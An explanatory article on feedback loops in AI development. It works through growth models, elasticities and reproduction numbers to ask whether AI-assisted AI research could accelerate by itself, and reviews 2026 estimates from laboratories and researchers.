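# Feedback loops in AI development: when they sustain themselves and when they reverse

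## What are the feedback loops in AI development?

Feedback loops in AI development are chains of causes through which progress in AI contributes to further progress in AI. Two loops matter most here. In the research loop, better AI makes AI research more productive, and that research produces better AI. In the investment loop, better AI raises revenue and investors' expectations, which bring in money for the computing power and staff that make better AI. Both loops were operating in the large AI companies by 2026. Economists, AI researchers and the companies themselves disagree about how strong the loops are and whether they could speed up progress without increasing help from outside.

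Suppose people choose a restaurant partly by how busy it looks. A good week fills the tables, full tables draw in passers-by, and the next week is busier. This is a reinforcing loop, in which a change causes more change in the same direction. The same loop can also make business worse. After a bad month, empty tables put off passers-by, and the next month is worse. The restaurant also has a balancing loop, in which a change sets off a response that counteracts the change. Once the queue reaches the street corner, some people give up and eat elsewhere. Whether the restaurant keeps getting busier depends on which loop is stronger at the time, and that can change as the queue grows.

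### What goes into AI progress

Companies build AI models using researchers' work, data, algorithms and computing power (compute). They use compute for final training runs, which produce the models they release; for experiments, which test ideas beforehand; and for inference, which means running a finished model for customers or the company's own staff. Experiments use a large share of research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs.

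Algorithms are the methods by which a model learns. Researchers measure progress in them as algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700. Better algorithms and more chips can partly substitute for each other. An improvement that halves the compute a model needs has roughly the same effect as doubling the training compute, although some improvements help only very large models.

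Capability is harder to measure. One common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

Some of these quantities are stocks, which accumulate, and others are flows, which add to or reduce a stock. If a company with 1,000 AI chips installs 300 and scraps 100 in a year, its stock rises to 1,200. If it installs only 50 the next year and again scraps 100, the stock falls to 1,150 even though the company is still adding chips. Knowledge of algorithms is also a stock, but it hardly wears out, so a laboratory that cuts its research budget keeps what it has already learned.

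Economists use elasticity to measure how strongly one quantity responds to another. It is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. If 1 percent more researchers make 0.5 percent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives the loop strength, which measures how much of an initial improvement comes back. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 percent better algorithms make a model 2 percent more capable, and that each 1 percent of capability raises the pace of discovery by 0.3 percent. The loop strength is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so a 1 percent gain in algorithms comes back as a 0.6 percent faster pace of discovery. When several loops run through the same algorithms, their strengths add up, and in the simplest models growth speeds up by itself only if the total is greater than one.

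### The research loop and the investment loop

The research loop starts when researchers hand a capable model parts of their job, such as writing code or running an experiment that somebody has already specified. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025.

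That extra work yields more algorithmic improvements, though not in proportion, because ideas have to be tested in experiments that use compute, and people still choose most of the problems and judge the results. Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code. Successful improvements add to algorithmic efficiency, so the company can train a more capable model with the same compute and give it a larger share of the next round of research. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop.

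A balancing effect works against it. People tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones can be increasingly hard to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady technical growth has required more and more research, and Cunningham and colleagues start by assuming that the same may be true of AI.

The investment loop starts with the same capable model but runs through the laboratory's customers. A better model does more useful work, so more people pay for it and revenue rises. It also changes what investors expect, and they can provide money long before customers do. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that revenue at AI companies is growing around threefold a year, with some outliers, but note that investors still finance most of the laboratories' spending.

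Laboratories spend the money on staff and compute. Much of the compute belongs to hyperscalers, which are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, or to neoclouds, which are younger companies that rent out AI chips and have mostly borrowed the money to buy them. Once new data centres are built and have power, laboratories use the additional compute to train larger models and run more experiments, and capability rises again. This loop would work even if AI did no research. But the research loop uses the same chips, so money raised on the strength of a good model also pays for the experiments that the research loop depends on.

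When Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model, they assume that investment in compute rises one for one with economic output. That is a fair simplification for a whole economy over a long period, but a much weaker one for a laboratory whose lenders may change their minds in a few weeks. They also say that nobody has yet credibly estimated how laboratories' financing costs respond to better models.

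Hardware adds two more loops, which Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) treats separately. AI could take over design work at semiconductor companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so that each new chip does more. AI-run robots and revenue from AI could also expand the factories that make the chips. Data forms another loop, because as AI spreads through the economy, its use generates data that developers can train later models on.

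### Two common confusions

AI can improve AI without progress accelerating, as a small example from Forethought shows. A system with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of them, which is 2 units, so its inputs grow by 1 percent. Later it has 400 units of input, produces 40 units of output and reinvests 4, so its inputs grow by 1 percent again. The feedback loop continues, but the growth rate stays the same. If the 400 units had produced 80, growth would have risen to 2 percent. If they had produced only 30, it would have fallen to 0.75 percent, with the loop still in place.

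So a rising share of AI-written code does not by itself show that there is a feedback loop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about AI participation in research generally, which forms a loop only if the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. When most people talk of a runaway, they mean self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even though nothing supplied from outside, such as human researchers or training compute, is growing. The opposite outcome is fading, in which progress continues but its growth rate falls because the loop is too weak to offset rising difficulty.

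A reinforcing loop can also run in reverse. In Forethought's example the system grows in every case because nothing in it wears out, but chips do wear out and budgets can shrink. A loop reverses when a stock it depends on, such as compute in service or research budgets, shrinks and this causes further shrinkage. In the investment loop, a fall in funding could lead a company to install fewer chips than it retires. Its next model would then disappoint, customers and investors would lose interest, and funding would fall again. Anthropic warns that a sudden loss of compute or electricity would slow progress and make further investment more expensive for the laboratories, which is the beginning of such a chain. It doesn't discuss the later steps, and it considers a stall in AI progress unlikely.

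Fading and reversal look alike at first because both appear as slower progress. A laboratory in a fading loop still has its chips and staff but gains less from each round, while one in a reversal loses some of the resources it would have used in the next round.

Whether a loop is self-sustaining is a separate question from whether it is self-financed. A loop is self-financed when its own revenue covers replacing worn-out equipment and the next round of investment. Otherwise it depends on outside equity, debt or subsidy from people who expect future returns. A laboratory could have self-sustaining acceleration without being self-financed if its models found improvements faster and faster on a fixed set of chips while investors covered the losses. A profitable company could also use its earnings to buy a bigger data centre every year while its research moved at a steady pace.

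A loop with either property still depends on things outside it. Self-sustaining acceleration means that the outside inputs need not grow, but a laboratory still needs them. A company that covers its own costs also has external dependencies, which are things that the loop needs but does not produce. Credit is one of them for most AI companies today. Even a company with no debts would need chips, electricity and building permits.

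### Where the idea comes from

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, described the most extreme form of the research loop in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extended the argument from 2001 onwards and popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which he may also have coined. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post of December 2008, he argued that a process capable of improving other processes, once turned on itself, should either flatline or take off, with almost no chance of progress at a human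 pace. Yudkowsky (2013) left the outcome more open in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which asked how large the returns on reinvested thinking are. His example was the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. As long as each neutron led on average to less than one new neutron, the reaction levelled off, but at 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes. The economists' threshold of one separates growth that speeds up from growth that slows down, whereas Fermi's separated growth from no growth.

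"Recursive self-improvement" (RSI) has since come to mean several incompatible things. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, list these meanings in a short research note. All of them involve some feedback from what models can do to how fast models improve. For Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, any such feedback is enough. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he requires a closed loop in which each model brings a bigger improvement than the last and friction does not cancel the gains. He expects friction to prevent this, and progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, requires full autonomy, meaning an AI system that designs and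 develops its own successor.

These differences can produce opposite headlines from much the same evidence. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems, while Anthropic writes "We are not there yet." Even one company's usage can look inconsistent. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted Anthropic on AI "contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself" and called that recursive self-improvement, but a month later Anthropic's own article reserved the term for full autonomy. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records that Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which laboratories merely see their productivity compound. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term most broadly, applying it even where people do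 almost all the work and the gains soon fizzle out.

The METR researchers, who also co-wrote the economics paper, abandoned RSI as a technical term. They instead ask how strong the feedback is and whether it is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly uses a "reproduction number" that compares the gain from AI's help with the rate at which research gets harder. Both approaches face the same gap in the evidence. The METR researchers say the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model raises the rate of algorithmic progress.

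## When does AI-assisted AI research accelerate by itself, and when does it fade?

With a fixed amount of computing power, AI-assisted research accelerates by itself if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1 percent. If the pace rises by less, progress fades. This condition comes from a model of ordinary economic growth, and researchers can at least try to measure whether it holds.

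### The Jones model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995. In it, the flow of new ideas depends on the number of researchers (L) and on the stock of ideas they already have (A). Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI by letting A stand for algorithmic efficiency. Economists often write it like this:

improvements per year = constant × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because some of them find the same things. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The elasticity of new improvements with respect to A is 1 − β, so if β were zero, a 1 percent larger A would bring 1 percent more improvements per year. The larger β is, the less the existing stock of ideas helps researchers find new ones.

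The growth rate of A is the improvements per year divided by A itself. With the number of researchers fixed, it therefore varies as A to the power (elasticity − 1). Suppose algorithmic efficiency is growing at 40 percent a year, and see what happens to that rate as A rises:

| Total elasticity | Growth rate at the start | After A has quadrupled | After A has quadrupled again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
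| 0.5 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 40% | about 53% | about 70% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the growth rate halves each time capability quadruples, so growth fades. As the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth in this case is quadratic and still passes every level eventually. At an elasticity of 1, growth is exponential, and at 1.2 the growth rate rises by about a third with each quadrupling.

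Most industries seem to be in the fading regime and grow steadily only because they keep hiring more researchers. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no duplication, a field that has quadrupled A needs twice as many researchers to keep its old growth rate.

Growth has accelerated by itself in at least one large historical case, that of human population. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Forethought's explanation is that more people could both farm more land and think of better ways to farm it.

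### Adding AI as a researcher

In Jones's model, better algorithms affect discovery only directly, by making the next idea easier or harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues add the core loop, which gives better algorithms a second path to discovery, through more capable AI. With human researchers and training compute held fixed, the condition becomes:

direct elasticity + (response of capabilities to algorithms × response of discovery to capabilities) > 1

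The product in brackets is the strength of the core loop, which was 0.6 in the earlier invented example. In a field where the direct elasticity is 0.5, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates, with the growth rate rising by about 15 percent each time A quadruples. In a field where it is 0.3, the total is 0.9 and the growth rate falls by about 13 percent each time A quadruples. The same AI help still slows that fall, but isn't enough to prevent it.

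The AI path has to make up for β, but it has to reach 1 by itself only if existing ideas give no direct help. These elasticities can change, so a total above 1 today may not still be above 1 next year.

### Why full automation is not enough

In the Jones model, progress accelerates under fully automated research only if λ is larger than β, a condition missing from Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. When AI does all the research, the amount of AI labour, L, is the available compute multiplied by how efficiently the AI runs on it, so L grows in proportion to A. Ord substitutes this into the equation, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. If λ is 0.7, progress accelerates when β is 0.5 (an exponent of 1.2) but fades when β is 0.9 (an exponent of 0.8).

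Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with whole numbers in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI, so after two months the same chips run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Progress fizzles out because the work needed for each doubling triples while the workforce only doubles.

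Now suppose each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs three papers and takes a month and a half, and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. The infinitely many doublings take eight months in total. Ideas still get harder to find, but more slowly than the workforce grows.

Progress could be dramatic even if it later fades, because full automation would bring a one-off jump in the amount of research, whether or not progress then accelerated. Eth and Davidson estimate that the compute used to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. As a rough estimate, they suggest that software efficiency might then double every month or two, compared with roughly every six months when they wrote. In one of their fading scenarios, the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35 percent longer than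 the last. Software would still become roughly 30 times more efficient in a bit under a year. An outside observer could easily mistake the first few months for self-sustaining acceleration.

### The case that progress would accelerate

Whether the loop accelerates after full automation depends on how fast software improves relative to the effort that goes into it. Eth and Davidson measure this with a number r, which is how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the Jones model r is λ divided by β, so it passes 1 exactly when λ overtakes β. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. The two numbers differ, but they cross 1 together.)

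We can estimate r without waiting for automated researchers, because human researchers have been improving software for decades and the number of people in a field gives a rough measure of effort. For algorithms in general, the median improvement was 28 percent a year on problems with large datasets, while the supply of programmers and computer scientists in the United States grew by around 7 percent a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an r of about 4, though Eth and Davidson recommend treating this estimate with particular caution. The other estimates come from Epoch AI's analyses of single fields.

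| Field | Central estimate of r |
| --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition, the closest of these to modern AI, has a range of 0.8 to 2.4, so even it doesn't settle whether r is above or below 1. Eth and Davidson then raise their best guess to between 1 and 4, because efficiency figures leave out two things that might each double r. One is the gains from fine-tuning and from the tools built around a model, and the other is the ability to do things that no earlier system could do. They then lower the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical data comes from years in which researchers had more and more compute to experiment with. These adjustments are as large as the original estimate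 and rest more on judgement than measurement. Eth and Davidson call acceleration "at least decently likely" and say that nobody can be confident either way.

Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill later estimated, in the Forethought note on automated research, about a 50 percent chance that software alone would sustain acceleration, 65 percent for chip technology alone and 80 percent for chip production alone.

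Their reasoning for chips is similar. Recently, each doubling of hardware research has doubled chip performance about five times. They lower that to three because hardware research depends on more than human thinking, then double it because better chips also allow smarter models. Finally, they reduce the result because engineers have already made the easy gains and chips are approaching physical limits, which leaves a figure they consider comfortably above 1. The argument for chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in the robots raises the figure above 1.

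When several loops run together, their r values add up, which raises the combined chances to about 75 percent for software and chip technology and about 90 percent for all three. These are rough guesses by three people, who describe their own note as rough. They assume that AI has already taken over the work, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. The loops with the best odds are also the slow ones, because they require building factories. If compute is fixed, the relevant estimate is about 50 percent.

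### What about the elasticities below one?

Direct elasticities are well below 1 in the traditional industries economists have studied. Cunningham and colleagues report that estimates for software and AI algorithms also fall short of the condition for self-sustaining acceleration unless there is a further feedback loop. One of the studies they cite for this is by Eth and Davidson, which seems odd because it is also the best-known argument for acceleration.

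A low direct elasticity is compatible with acceleration, but all of the acceleration then has to come through the AI path. In image recognition, for example, r is 1.4. If there is no duplication, β is about 0.71 and the direct elasticity is only 0.29. With a fixed number of human researchers, quadrupling A would cut the growth rate by nearly two thirds. If AI supplied all the labour, and the labour grew in proportion to A, the total elasticity would be 1.29, and the same quadrupling would raise the growth rate by almost half.

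Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1: the return to research, the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and the response of capabilities to better algorithms. Eth and Davidson's r is the return to research. By assuming full automation, they in effect set the product of the other two factors to 1, because 1 percent more efficient AI then means 1 percent more research labour. While people still do much of the work, the product of those two factors could be a good deal smaller, and based on the rough numbers available, Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is currently below the threshold. The product of those two factors could also eventually exceed 1. Ord notes that a model counting only efficiency is something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could work on becoming smarter as well as cheaper to run.

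A more basic objection to counting AI labour this way is that it treats researchers as interchangeable. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much of that work AI can do with a given amount of compute.

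In his model, efficiency and capability can't replace each other. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster, but progress is limited by the tasks people still do. Under his estimate of how far one task can substitute for another, automating half the tasks can raise research output at most about sixfold, however many AI researchers the chips can run. Automating 90 percent raises that limit to more than 350-fold. If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but the same chips have to cover them all and the AI workforce doesn't grow. Acceleration therefore requires the returns to both kinds of progress to exceed 1, and the lower return determines the pace.

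Tadepalli's simulations met both conditions in 49 percent of cases, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent. The 49 percent figure is close to the Forethought estimate for software, but the agreement may be less reassuring than it sounds because he draws on some of the same literature and leaves out limits on training and experimental compute. Acceleration doesn't require full automation in his model either. AI never takes over every task, but progress can still accelerate if the human share shrinks fast enough.

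### Growth spurts

Even when the condition holds, it may hold only for a while. One reason is that AI may help with some parts of the work and not with others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two processes, with efficiencies A1 and A2. The compute costs of the two add up, so overall efficiency A follows the rule

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Say that both start at 2. Then 1/A is a half plus a half, and A is 1. Now let AI keep doubling A2 while nobody improves A1:

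| A1 | A2 | Overall A | Gain from the latest doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | |
| 2 | 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 8 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.78 | 11% |

A can never exceed 2, however much A2 improves. The process that AI is improving starts as half the total cost but soon makes up only a ninth of it, so further improvements barely raise overall efficiency. The next model then improves only slightly, which weakens the loop. Progress stalls unless AI learns to improve A1 too.

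The feedback loop also fades when there is little room left for improvement. A kernel is a low-level routine that carries out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels achieve 50 percent of what the chip could do, research can at most double their speed. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude and could improve much more.

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty describe a related pattern in their apple-picking model, where the apples are possible improvements. AI can reach apples up to a certain height, and people can reach higher. AI labour is abundant, so it soon picks everything within its reach, and then a thousand more copies of the same AI add very little. The next burst of improvements has to wait for an AI that can reach higher. This describes an agent spending a weekend optimising a training script well. It applies less obviously when the agent's discoveries go into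 training its successor, because the picking starts again if those discoveries let the successor reach higher.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making inference faster. A new model architecture is harder to check, because a design that works at small scale may disappoint in a full training run. If they are right, the early acceleration will show up in the work that is easiest to measure, and a temporary speedup could be mistaken for a lasting one. Ord reaches a stronger conclusion mathematically, which is that no finite amount of data can show whether a process will explode unless we assume that returns follow a simple power law.

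### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI research can accelerate without AI improving as quickly at other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones appear in the condition for the research loop to accelerate by itself, so AI could become very good at optimising AI while improving slowly at running a hospital or negotiating a contract.

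Broad capabilities would also accelerate if better algorithms kept improving them at the same rate. A shortage of suitable data might prevent that. Much recent training relies on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Ord doubts that current methods would work without such checks, even with unlimited compute. Mathematics and most programming are also easy to check, so the acceleration would probably extend beyond AI research. Cunningham and colleagues imagine long-standing mathematical puzzles being solved while progress in messier fields remains slow.

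Progress on a narrow task might also help with others. A system that optimizes only for a benchmark score could happen to find a way of learning from far fewer examples, which would be useful nearly everywhere. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely this is.

The choice of measure can cause similar confusion. A score based on how long an AI system works between mistakes goes to infinity when the system stops making them, while its accuracy on the same tasks only reaches 100 percent. Ord uses this example to show that a capability score can explode without anything very strange happening in the world. Whether growth is faster than exponential can also depend on the scale. In chess, steady gains in Elo rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning.

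### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists ask how many people each infected person goes on to infect. Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, asks a similar question about improvements in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. His reproduction number is

R = (potential gain × share that gets through) ÷ hardening

The potential gain is how much a small improvement in AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. Some of it is lost because people have to review AI-written code, experiments have to wait for chips, and some ideas fail when engineers try them in a real training run. Hardening is how much more difficult the next improvement is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an improvement could make research 10 percent more productive, that 60 percent of this gain gets through, and that the next improvement is 8 percent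 harder. R is then 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75, and the effect shrinks over successive rounds. If the laboratory got better at testing and using AI's ideas, and 90 percent of the gain got through, R would be about 1.1 and the effect would grow.

This is essentially the Jones model's condition in another form. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so his hardening corresponds to β, which is 1 minus the direct elasticity, and his gain corresponds to the strength of the core loop. In the earlier example with a core loop of 0.6 and a direct elasticity of 0.5, R is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. With a direct elasticity of 0.3, it is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. The two conditions lead to the same conclusion in each case, and Burtsev describes them as closely related.

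In the simplest form of his version, extra money and chips don't change R. They make improvements arrive sooner but also use up the easy ideas sooner, and the two effects cancel. So AI could progress very fast with R below 1, or slowly just after R has passed 1, and we can't tell from a steep line on a benchmark chart whether R is above 1.

Burtsev's illustrations show that AI feedback can bring progress forward by years without sustaining itself. Without any feedback, his imaginary AI reaches a first level of capability after 24 years and a much higher one after 96. With weak feedback, R never reaches 1, but the AI reaches the two levels after about 21 and 74 years. With stronger feedback, R rises slightly above 1 for a time, then drops back before the AI reaches the first level. The AI still reaches the two levels sooner, after about 13 and 25 years, because the gains from the growth spurt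 remain after it ends. Burtsev chose these settings to show different kinds of behaviour, and nobody has measured most of the quantities involved, so the years have no value as forecasts.

He also shows that looking at one laboratory at a time can be misleading. In a pair of identical laboratories, for example, each unit of improvement at one might lead to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.5 at the other. Each laboratory's own reproduction number is then 0.7, which is below 1, but the pair's is 1.2. Published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs could all carry improvements between laboratories, and an estimate based on a single company's productivity would miss these gains.

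### How fast could it get?

In the simplest equations, any elasticity above 1 sends A to infinity in a finite time. With an elasticity of 1.2 and growth that starts at 40 percent a year, this takes twelve and a half years. Ord doubts that anybody in the field believes this literally, and he attributes the problem to the equations' assumption that each improvement feeds back instantly. Real improvements have to go through coding, testing and often a new training run before they can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the time for one full cycle the generation time.

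If the generation time is fixed, A can't become infinite in a finite time, because only a finite number of cycles fit into that time and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential. Burtsev similarly finds that each cycle can multiply the effect of an improvement by at most R, however much a laboratory spends. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the maximum is 2.25-fold a year.

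For growth to reach infinity, the generation time would have to shrink quickly towards zero. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, described such a process in 1985. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, including the ones they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continues, their speed becomes infinite after four years. But if designing and making a new chip always takes at least a month, the doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, then one month each. At that point the acceleration ends, leaving very rapid exponential growth.

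Ord finds it plausible that growth in AI research would accelerate from its human pace to a much faster machine pace as AI took over more of the loop, stay there for a while without accelerating further, and then slow as the methods or the hardware approached their limits.

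## How strong is the research loop now?

In mid-2026 the research loop was probably a little over half as strong as it would need to be for progress to accelerate by itself, according to a rough calibration that Cunningham and colleagues published in September. Some of the calibration's inputs are uncertain enough to reverse that conclusion. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's pace of progress at about twice its earlier rate. The two results are compatible, because a loop can double the pace without being strong enough to sustain acceleration.

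### The calibration line by line

Three factors have to multiply to more than 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate two of them, the return to research and the response of capabilities to better algorithms, and then calculate how large the third, the response of research effort to AI capabilities, would have to be.

The return to research can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. By a 2024 estimate, efficiency triples every year. Two measures of research effort, staff at the leading laboratories and the supply of AI chips, have each grown about threefold a year. Using continuous growth rates, the return is therefore about ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. This shortcut works only while progress is steady, as it roughly was until recently.

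They use 6.5 for the response of capabilities to algorithms. They measure capability as the exponential of the ECI, so each ECI point is the same percentage gain in capability. They then fit a line to the scores and training compute of the models in Epoch's data, and find that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2). They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same.

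The response of research effort therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra ECI point has to make research about 15 percent more productive. Switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, would by itself have had to increase Anthropic's research output by about 15 percent.

They estimate the actual productivity gain over the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no net help when 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, alongside Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. For 2026 they use a survey in the system card (the technical document published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. The productivity gain per point is then ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9 percent.

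The product of the three factors is Burtsev's reproduction number, R, so on these figures R is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56. For R to reach 1, the engineers would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive over those 16 points.

### Which inputs are guesses

Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The table shows what happens when one input changes and the others stay the same.

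| Change to the calibration | Gain needed per ECI point | Observed gain per ECI point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Return to research is 1.9 | 8% | 9% |
| AI already gave a 1.3-fold boost in early 2025 | 15% | 7% |
| Engineers are now twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
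| Labour is only a third of research input | 15% | 3% |

Two of these changes put the loop over the threshold, and both concern the return to research. The threefold figure for algorithmic efficiency covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year for the whole training process, and one of 2.5-fold for pretraining at the largest scale. The return of 1.9 comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. The ranges around those estimates run from 0.4 to 3.2, so the return could also be well below 1.

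Research effort may also have grown faster than the calibration assumes, which would raise the threshold. The calibration leaves out the inference compute that laboratories spend on research, because none of them publishes the figure. If inference were a tenth of research spending and grew 100-fold in a year, the return to research would fall to about 0.76 and the gain needed per point would rise to 20 percent.

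The 6.5 figure is better measured, but it rests on the assumption that better algorithms are a perfect substitute for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs. If so, a laboratory with fixed training compute would gain less capability from each new algorithm, and the threshold would again be higher.

There is almost no direct evidence of how research effort responds to AI capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold self-report is very likely an overestimate, and it describes engineers' own work, which is only one input to research. Both problems make the loop look stronger than it is. Averaging over 16 points has the opposite effect, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest points may each be worth more than 9 percent even if the average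 is lower.

### Measures of AI's help

The broadest survey, by METR, reached 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR (2026) reported in May that the median respondent thought AI made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was asked, and about three times as fast. Asked the same question about three dates, respondents recalled that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, estimated 2 times for March 2026 and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew how badly people had misjudged AI's effect on their work before.

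Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. The figure for Mythos Preview in April was fourfold. In the autumn, informal polls on the company's Slack averaged about twelvefold among users of its best internal model. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Such polls are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it objected to the staff survey's sample size, its coarse answer options and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

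Counts of code don't rely on self-report, but lines of code may differ in value. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, ran this figure through several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. He had to assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. An earlier guess, on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was that even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

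Anthropic also has an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from about 1 percent early in 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Because the index measures who did the research, it could rise substantially without the laboratory discovering anything sooner.

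In July 2026, OpenAI said the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. The increase shows that OpenAI thinks coding agents are worth a lot of scarce compute, though the returns on that compute may fall quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists compete to train quickly. The agent found the first improvements cheaply but had roughly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People were still making progress, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement. The agent's results come from a single run.

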